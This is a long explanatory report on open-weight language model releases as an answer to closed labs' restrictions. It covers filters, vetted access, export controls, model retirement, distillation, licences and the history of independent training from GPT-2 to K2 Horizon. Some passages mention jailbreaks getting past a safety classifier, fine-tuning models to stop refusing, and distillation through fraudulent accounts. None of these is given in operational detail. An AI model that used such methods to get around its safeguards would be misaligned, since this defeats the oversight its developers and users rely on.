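# Open release of frontier language models as an answer to closed labs' restrictions

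## What closed labs restrict and what releasing weights changes

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and write text and computer code. At any given time, a few models, called frontier models, are clearly more capable than the rest. Most of them belong to companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that keep them on servers they control. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the companies decide who may use the models, for what purpose, from where and for how long.

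One proposed answer to these restrictions is open release, in which another organization publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, run and modify without the closed company's permission. This works only if two conditions hold. The release must lift the restriction that users complain about, which it does less often than one might expect. And an organization that can afford to train a near-frontier model must prefer giving it away to selling access to it.

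### Weights, hosting and fine-tuning

What a model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and a powerful enough computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a licensed host such as Amazon's or Google's cloud. Because every request passes through machines that the developer or its partner controls, the developer can enforce its restrictions by blocking or logging requests, closing accounts or switching the model off. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let customers deal with only under supervision and others let customers take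 home.

Holding the weights also allows fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes how a model behaves at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. A law firm can use it to make a model write in the style of the firm's contracts, and the same procedure can make a model less likely to refuse requests. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what to permit and keep the resulting weights.

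Large models are harder to run at home. Many recent ones have far more weights, or parameters, than they use at once. The network contains many separate blocks, and for each token (a word or a piece of one) a small routing component picks a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. All of them must be kept in memory, which takes 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors can hold. The computation depends on the active parameters, each of which needs roughly two arithmetic operations (FLOP), or about 74 billion in total per token. Using all 671 billion parameters would take about eighteen times as many. Such a model is therefore cheap to serve to thousands of customers but impractical on a laptop, and most people who use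 one rent it from a hosting company. Any hosting company can offer it, subject to the licence, so no single firm can withdraw it from everybody, as the owner of a closed model can.

### Five kinds of restriction

Ordinary users mostly encounter refusals and filters. Developers train their models to decline certain requests, and they also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block it when it looks dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why. Classifiers make mistakes, and some users write prompts designed to trick them, known as jailbreaks. If the filter also blocks a wide band of requests that are probably benign, a prompt that gets slightly past it usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made this band much wider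 for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, accepting that it would frustrate users so that the company could offer the model's other abilities to everyone. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic says this one stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging.

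Much of the burden of these restrictions falls on security professionals, because looking for a flaw to repair resembles looking for one to exploit. Many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had the same problem when it investigated a break-in on its own servers.

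Developers also reserve some capabilities for users they have vetted. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. In the announcement, excerpted in Willison (2026), the company argued that the software industry needed time to prepare because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Partners could use it for $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June the company launched the next generation as two versions of one underlying model, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for the Glasswing partners.

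OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get the general version within days. As OpenAI had announced two days before the release, the advanced cyber functions went to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme named Daybreak Blue. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI would not name the organisations. OpenAI's stated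 reason for vetting is safety, which is plausible, but vetted access is also a product, and Fortune reported that the company counts on defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

Other restrictions exclude users by country, nationality or company. Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and cites national security. In June 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the order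 gave no details of the security concern, and that one narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic later tested the exploit in the Amazon report on other models, and all of them could reproduce it, including Kimi K2.7, from a family that the Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes as open weights. If that test is sound, the order did little to keep this particular ability from foreign users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

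A company can also lose access because of who owns it. Cursor, a code editor, had offered OpenAI's models for nearly four years when Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying the editor on 12 November. OpenAI's stated reasons, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), were that Musk's companies had broken contracts before and that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI then extended the deadline, and the cutoff never took effect. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement covering Cursor, now renamed Grok Build, with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*. Negotiation ended both this exclusion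 and the government's, and the excluded users did not regain access through an open-weight model in either case.

Closed labs also retire models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Anthropic gave a more general reason for retiring models when it set out its policy on old models in November 2025: the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, but customers cannot use the retired models. The law firm Steptoe, writing about the Fable 5 order, warned that a team that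 standardises on one model can lose access to it for an indefinite period. Developers usually give notice before retiring a model, but customers cannot get it back unless the developer changes its mind.

The remaining restriction is a contract term that forbids customers to use a closed model's outputs to build competing models. It is aimed mainly at distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek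 for only about 150,000.

Anthropic says it objects to distillation because the practice gives a competitor years of work at a fraction of the cost, produces copies that are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and undermines American export controls on advanced chips. The company identified the three firms it accuses from its own records of internet addresses, account details and timing. Outsiders cannot inspect those records, and all three firms compete with Anthropic.

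### Open-weight, fully open and the licence

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that anyone with the right equipment can use the weights to run the model, and can use the data and code to build a similar one. Most of the well-known downloadable models, such as DeepSeek's, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen, are open-weight only. Fully open models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, come mostly from research organisations. Nvidia's Nemotron models lie in between, because Nvidia has published much of their training data but not all of it.

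"Open source" has a narrower meaning than everyday use suggests. The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition for software since 1998, requires among other things that a licence not discriminate against any person, group or field of use. In October 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. An open-source AI system must come with its weights, its code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, though the data itself may stay private. Most open-weight models don't meet the AI definition because they disclose too little about their training data, and many also have licences that don't meet the software definition.

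Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, divides model licences into two kinds in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*. Permissive licences let people use, modify, sell and redistribute a model as long as they keep the notice, while custom licences add conditions.

| Licence | What it asks of the user | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Keep the notice | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), MiMo (Xiaomi) |
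| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notice | Qwen (Alibaba), gpt-oss (OpenAI), Gemma 4 (Google) |
| Custom, with a revenue condition | A separate agreement above a threshold | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) and Muse Spark Open (Meta), $20 million, for companies that sell hosted access; MiniMax M3, $20 million a year |
| Custom, with a branding condition | Display the model's name | Llama 4 (Meta), "Built with Llama" |
| Custom, with rules on use | Obey an acceptable-use policy | Llama and Muse (Meta), MiniMax M3, Gemma 1 to 3 (Google) |

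One model can carry several of these conditions at once. Lambert does not count the custom licences as open source, although news reports often do. CBS News, for example, describes Kimi as both open-weight and open source. Lambert adds that courts have not yet tested many of the terms and that the branding rules have largely never taken hold. The revenue condition probably matters most to someone trying to escape a closed developer's restrictions, because it applies to the hosting companies through which most people use models too large for their own machines.

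### Which restrictions an open release lifts

Releasing a new model's weights gives users a substitute for a closed model but doesn't change the closed model itself. Claude is still filtered, for example, and GPT-4o is still retired. How much the substitute helps depends on what the closed lab withheld.

An open release fully protects users from losing a model when its developer retires it. The developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a team that builds on an open-weight model can run the same version for as long as it has the hardware. This protection covers only models whose weights were released. People who missed GPT-4o wanted that specific model, including its manner, and no other developer's release could give them that.

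Releasing weights also removes exclusion by country, nationality or company, at least as a matter of access. Once the file is on many servers around the world, no one checks a downloader's nationality, and a company does not lose access when its ownership changes. The licence still requires a hosting company above a revenue threshold to negotiate, and a government can try to stop developers from publishing weights at all. But a customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June still had Anthropic's older models, so an open-weight model would have had to beat Claude Opus 4.8 to be worth switching to.

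Releasing weights also weakens the ban on distillation, because a permissive licence lets developers train on a model's outputs. Developers can learn more from an open-weight model than from a closed one, since the weights let them see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while a closed service typically returns little beyond the text. But a student model learns mainly what its teacher can do, so permission to distil a weaker model is of little use to a developer who wants Claude's level of skill. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends in significant part on what they extracted from American models. If that is right, some of the open-weight models that free users from closed developers' terms exist because somebody broke those terms, and stricter enforcement would make the next ones weaker.

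An open-weight model can replace a closed model reserved for vetted users only if it is comparable in the skill that the closed developer restricts. Writing good essays, for example, would not make a model a substitute for Mythos Preview. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a margin that varies with the task, and some developers have begun to widen it deliberately in cybersecurity. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of recent models before releasing them, as Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026. This is harder to undo than a refusal, because the user has to teach the model to write exploits, which takes data and skill, rather than just train it to stop declining.

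Releasing a model's weights lets people run it without the developer's external filters, but the refusals trained into the model remain. The classifiers that Anthropic runs around Fable 5, for example, are separate systems on its own servers, and a download of the weights alone would not include them. A user who runs an open-weight model on private hardware therefore faces no outside filter, though a hosting company may add one. Most open models go through some safety training, the founder of the security firm Mindgard told CBS News, and a user who switches to another developer's model may meet refusals that the old one never had. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write harmless replacements for questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. A user who leaves an American model over its caution about hacking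 may find a Chinese one more helpful with hacking but evasive about Chinese politics. After a release, people other than the developer usually make modified versions with the refusals removed.

Readers learn little from an announcement that a powerful model is now open. Any such release since 2019 raises four questions. Who paid for it, and why? A charity, a chip maker and a start-up in search of customers will stop paying for different reasons. How close did the model come to the best closed model of its day? Which restriction did it lift? A model can free its users from a ban on their country and still refuse the same requests. And could the releaser keep doing it? A model that matches the frontier one summer has usually fallen behind by the next, so a single release lifts a restriction only for a while. A releaser may also withhold later weights, as Alibaba did in the autumn of 2026 with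 the latest flagship of Qwen, one of the most downloaded open-weight families in the world.

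## Outsiders who trained their own models, from GPT-2 to Olmo 3

The oldest case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word, and it could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the trained model because it was concerned about malicious uses, and it released a version with 124 million parameters instead. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model but expected few organisations to do so at first, which would leave time to discuss how the field should handle such releases.

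### The copies of GPT-2

Critics called OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai did not claim to know which side was right, but he set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) because he thought it had received little careful attention.

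In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and watching for misuse in between. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month and one with 774 million on 20 August. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 that spring. Google lent its own AI chips to researchers for free through the TensorFlow Research Cloud, and Leahy found that the programme's staff usually gave him what he asked for. As he recounts in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he trained his model for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He put in around 200 hours of work and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on collecting the data and testing the code. In June he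 announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change Leahy's mind. He was then persuaded by Buck Shlegeris, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Shlegeris's argument had little to do with GPT-2. He said that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Overriding OpenAI's concerns would weaken that habit. Six days after his first announcement, Leahy said he would not release the model.

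Leahy's model was weaker than he had thought. In an *Addendum* to his posts, he compared it with GPT-2 by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy 109.47. On two other collections of text, his copy scored 43.79 to GPT-2's 18.67 and 202.29 to GPT-2's 36.51. Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed the gap on differences between his training settings and OpenAI's, some of which OpenAI had never disclosed.

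Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, succeeded where Leahy had failed. They published their copy on 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter version. The accompanying post, *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which the same Google programme had provided free. They took most of their code and settings from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Following OpenAI's description, they gathered their training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. Their model reached perplexities close to GPT-2's on most test sets.

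The two students who copied GPT-2 gave two main reasons for publishing their model. They argued that OpenAI's caution made sense only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and they had copied it with no experience of language models. They also argued that defenders needed such models, because a large language model was the best available detector of text written by a similar model. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the copy looked slightly less powerful than the original but that nobody had had time to test it properly. Before publishing, the students had tried to consult OpenAI by writing to the GPT-2 paper's lead author, but they never heard back.

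OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). The release of OpenGPT-2 had therefore lifted the restriction about eleven weeks early. OpenAI did not cite the copy as a reason, although it conceded that motivated people could replicate a language model without any release. Its main evidence was a survey by Cornell University researchers, in which readers rated the credibility of generated text out of 10. They gave the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the full model seemed to add little to what was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

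### EleutherAI, BLOOM and the pursuit of GPT-3

OpenAI's next model was much harder to copy. GPT-3, described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and customers could use it only through OpenAI's service. Training a model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, because the computer must also calculate how to adjust every weight. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

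Leahy and a few others founded EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. (Leahy later changed course and, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from artificial superintelligence.) The group started out using chips that Google provided for free. It published GPT-Neo in March 2021, in sizes up to 2.7 billion parameters, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J that June. GPT-J performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size, so the volunteers had clearly learned how to train models, but they still lacked the hardware to train one thirty times larger.

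For its next model, EleutherAI turned to CoreWeave, then a small cloud company, which lent it 96 of Nvidia's A100 processors. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. In EleutherAI's own tests on LAMBADA, this time counting correct answers, GPT-J got about 68% right, GPT-NeoX-20B 72% and the largest GPT-3 75%. The gap on that test was small, but GPT-NeoX-20B came out 21 months after GPT-3, and OpenAI had by then trained newer versions to follow instructions. EleutherAI then turned to research on how models learn rather than building a 175-billion-parameter model, and in 2023 it published Pythia, a set of small models for that research.

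BigScience, a project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, did reach GPT-3's size. French public research bodies granted it computing time worth an estimated €3 million. The researchers trained their model, BLOOM, for about three and a half months on 384 A100 processors of the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris and released it in July 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and took slightly more computation than GPT-3, but it did worse in English. When Stanford researchers compared thirty models later that year in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, BLOOM ranked above GPT-NeoX-20B but below the original GPT-3, and far below OpenAI's instruction-following version. This is probably partly because its training text covered 46 human languages and was less than a third English.

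BLOOM freed its users from OpenAI's service, but its licence listed forbidden uses, and running it took several servers' worth of processors, which few people owned. BigScience was also a single project, with a grant for one large training run. ChatGPT appeared four months after BLOOM, and BLOOM had no successor of comparable ambition.

### Who trains independently now

In his October 2026 lecture, Lambert lists seven key fully open releases for research since 2022. Four came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen in 2014. Lambert worked on these models, but the count still shows how few organisations regularly release fully open models.

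Ai2 published its current main family, Olmo 3, on 20 November 2025, in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. It trained the larger model on roughly 5.5 trillion tokens, using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In its technical report, the Olmo team put the cost of that model at about $2.75 million, assuming 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors at $2 an hour each. Three weeks later Ai2 released an improved reasoning version, Olmo 3.1 Think. Data Phoenix reports that this took 21 more days on 224 processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. The extra training raised the model's score by more than 20 points on an instruction-following test and by more than 5 on competition mathematics. Academic laboratories usually can't afford such sums, though a frontier run costs far more.

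In *Olmo 3*, a post about the launch in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert called the 32-billion-parameter model the best base model of its size and the first fully open reasoning model that large. He acknowledged that "these aren't huge models". According to GeekWire, Ai2 claimed better results than Stanford's Marin and Meta's Llama 3.1. These comparisons are with open models, one of them more than a year old at the time, and they don't show that Olmo 3 was close to the best closed models.

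Olmo 3 lifts the secrecy about how a model was made, a restriction that ordinary open-weight releases leave in place. Ai2 publishes the training data and copies of the model saved during training, so outsiders can look for the source of a behaviour. Ai2 says independent researchers have already used its releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning came from. This openness helps scientists who study models far more than it helps, for example, a hospital that wants the most capable assistant.

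In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 a combined $152 million for open models that support science, in a project led by Noah A. Smith, according to Ai2 (2025). Nvidia sells the processors on which most people train and run models, so it profits when more organisations do. In its more recent releases, however, Ai2 has not tried to match frontier models. *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, describes its newest family, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that researchers can study on modest hardware. In October 2026 Ai2 published software for training large mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of the parameters work on each token, which suggests it may yet attempt a larger model.

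Switzerland's federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and its national supercomputing centre used public research funds and a public supercomputer to train Apertus, which they released in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training data contained 15 trillion tokens and covered more than a thousand languages. Training the larger model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In its developers' tests, it matched Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had released fourteen months earlier, in general language understanding but was weaker in mathematics and code. The developers also excluded text from websites whose owners objected to its use, even if the pages had been collected before the objection, which left them less data than a commercial laboratory would use.

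Marin, which started at Stanford and now also involves the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its experiments while they are still running, including the failed ones. Its 32-billion-parameter model of 2025 took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to the figure for Olmo 3. Google, which also sells access to its own closed models, supplied the chips through the same programme, since renamed, that had supplied Leahy, the two Brown graduates and EleutherAI. It has thus lent hardware for independent training since the first copies of GPT-2.

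The fully open model with the strongest claim to be near the frontier comes from Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the Institute of Foundation Models published K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. They are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The institute belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which the government of Abu Dhabi founded and funds, and has existed only since May 2025, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes the launch as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for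 AI. A state with that aim can pay for models that earn nothing, as long as it considers the prestige worth the money.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of six models. The largest activates 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token and learned from about 17 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its H200 processors ran at 40% of their rated speed, the training would have needed about 1.7 million processor-hours, or perhaps $4 million at rental prices. This rough estimate covers only the final run. It excludes salaries, failed experiments, the generation of about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text that the team used alongside web text, and the other five models. One of those, a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for every token, took nearly twice as much computation as the largest model.

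After this general training, the team made five copies of the model and trained each on tasks in a different area, such as search or scientific reasoning. A program checked each attempt, and the training reinforced the behaviour that succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes and kept most of what each copy had gained. A final round of training on worked examples filled the remaining gaps.

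The team compared the result with four open-weight models and with two versions of GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra. K2 Horizon scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, ahead of all four open-weight models and one of the GPT-5.6 versions. It beat both GPT-5.6 versions in a simulated banking task but was clearly weaker in expert-level science. These are the developers' own tests, and their comparison did not include the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which had appeared in July and August. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, gave K2 Horizon 47 on its general index at launch, 30 points more than the institute's previous model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). The firm changed the index within days, so that score can't be compared with those it has since given to Astra and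 other closed models.

Full openness took longer than the launch reports implied. On the day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found that the licence was in order but the promised training data were still missing. By November the institute listed 21.6 terabytes of published data. For the later stages of training, it offers the programs that produced the data, which users can run to generate the data again. *Jais 3* (2026) has already built on the release by training the finished K2 Horizon models further in Arabic, which raised their average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points. This required only the weights, though the published data also showed how much Arabic the models had already been trained on.

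The table compares the main fully open models. Training compute is estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Model | Released | Main source of computing or money | Parameters | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | June 2021 | Google | 6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | CoreWeave | 20 billion | 6 × 10²² |
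| BLOOM | July 2022 | French public research bodies | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Swiss public institutions | 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | 2025 | Google | 32 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B | November 2025 | Ai2, with US public and Nvidia funds | 32 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | Abu Dhabi | 375 billion (23.6 billion active) | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

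### Pooled training over the internet

All of these groups depended on somebody who owned a large cluster. Some developers hope to do without one by pooling processors that belong to many people in many places. This is difficult because ordinary training requires the machines to communicate after every batch of text. Each machine processes a different batch and calculates how every weight should change to reduce the model's errors. The machines then average these changes and apply the same average to their own copies of the model. Without this averaging, each copy would learn only from its own share of the text, and the copies would soon differ too much to combine.

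For a model with 10 billion parameters, one set of changes is 20 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training requires exchanging many thousands of such sets. Each server in the cluster that trained K2 Horizon can send 3.2 terabits per second, so sending 20 gigabytes would take about a twentieth of a second. Over an internet connection of one gigabit per second, it would take nearly three minutes, and the processors would be idle for most of that time.

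Newer methods require fewer exchanges. Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the most influential one in *DiLoCo* (2023). Every group of machines starts with the same weights, trains alone for several hundred steps, then sends only the difference between its new and starting weights. The system averages these differences to update a shared model, which every group downloads before starting again. With eight groups and an exchange every 500 steps, the method matched ordinary training while sending 500 times less data, though the models tested had at most 400 million parameters. Later developers reduced the traffic further by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

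The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average tends to be a little worse than a model whose copies are kept synchronised throughout training, especially when many groups take part. In the simplest form of the method, every group must also hold the whole model in memory, so home computers can't be used to train large models. Participants may leave halfway through or send false updates, so the organisers need ways to check the contributions.

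The start-up Prime Intellect gave the first substantial demonstration of pooled training in November 2024 with INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model. It was trained on one trillion tokens in 42 days, using up to 112 H100 processors at a time on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, the same as GPT-NeoX-20B nearly three years earlier. The largest completed pooled run reported by the spring of 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It used some 5 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat more computation than GPT-3 but only a fifth as much as K2 Horizon's largest model. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and the organisers paid participants in a cryptocurrency. They compared the result with Llama 2 70B, a model from July 2023.

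Prime Intellect's later models are more capable, but the company did not train them from scratch. INTELLECT-2, released in May 2025, started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had published. Volunteers' machines around the world generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, and a central group of processors used the successful attempts to train the model. This method suits slow connections because volunteers only need to download the current weights occasionally and send back text. INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters and started from GLM-4.5-Air, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai had released. Prime Intellect trained it for about two months on 512 H200 processors in a single cluster, rather than on machines pooled over the internet.

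Models built on another firm's open weights are useful, but their makers depend on the firm that paid to train the original. If Z.ai and Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Prime Intellect would have to keep starting from those firms' old models or find the money for a full training run.

### Do withheld models always get rebuilt?

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, says that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have rebuilt GPT-2. This is a more careful lesson than the one people often draw from the episode, that withholding a model is pointless. The entry's condition was easy to meet in 2019, because OpenAI had published a description of its method and a small working version, another laboratory had published code for a similar model, and Google gave away the $50,000 of computing. Leahy's copy still failed because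 he lacked some of the details. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review at the time that staged release did little good for GPT-2, since the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent for later models.

Outsiders have fallen behind as the computation used to train frontier models has grown. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-4 in 2023 about 2 × 10²⁵, and xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 250,000 times as much as GPT-2. The last two estimates are very uncertain because closed developers rarely publish such figures. The Brown graduates trained at about the same scale as OpenAI. BLOOM used about a sixth of the computation of PaLM, the largest model Google had announced by then. Apertus used about an eightieth of Grok 4's, and the largest K2 Horizon model about a two-hundredth. A frontier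 run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and no programme of free research credits comes close to that.

Computation is an imperfect guide to ability, however. K2 Horizon was trained with about a ninth of GPT-4's estimated computation, yet it can carry out long coding and research tasks that were well beyond GPT-4. Better data and training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach any given level, so an outsider who could never have matched GPT-4 in 2023 can surpass it a few years later. The GPT-2 precedent therefore supports only the weaker claim that somebody outside the closed laboratory will probably reach a withheld level of ability in time. The delay was six months for GPT-2, while BLOOM still fell slightly short of GPT-3 after more than two years. A laboratory that withholds a model so that others can repair their software first may want no more than a delay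 of that length.

Outsiders did not discover most of the improvements that made training cheaper. The K2 Horizon team took the dimensions of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3, based the design of its two mixture-of-experts models on DeepSeek's, and based its initial target batch size on DeepSeek-V3. The universities and institutes that train fully open models have kept up as well as they have largely because companies with far larger budgets published their results. OpenAI and Anthropic now disclose much less about their methods than OpenAI did in 2019.

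## Meta's open releases, from LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was one of the companies whose published work helped outsiders most. In 2023 and 2024 its Llama models were the usual starting point for anyone who wanted to adapt a capable language model without training one. Meta paid for them with advertising, which brought in nearly all of its about $165 billion in revenue in 2024. In April 2026 it launched its best model as a closed one, and in October it published the weights of a slightly older version.

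### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The largest took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, some 40% more than BLOOM. It had just over a third of BLOOM's parameters but was trained on nearly four times as much text, which proved a better use of the computation. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version beat the original GPT-3, which was thirteen times its size, on most benchmarks. Small models of this quality were valuable to people without a data centre, because 13 billion parameters at four bits each take up about 6.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

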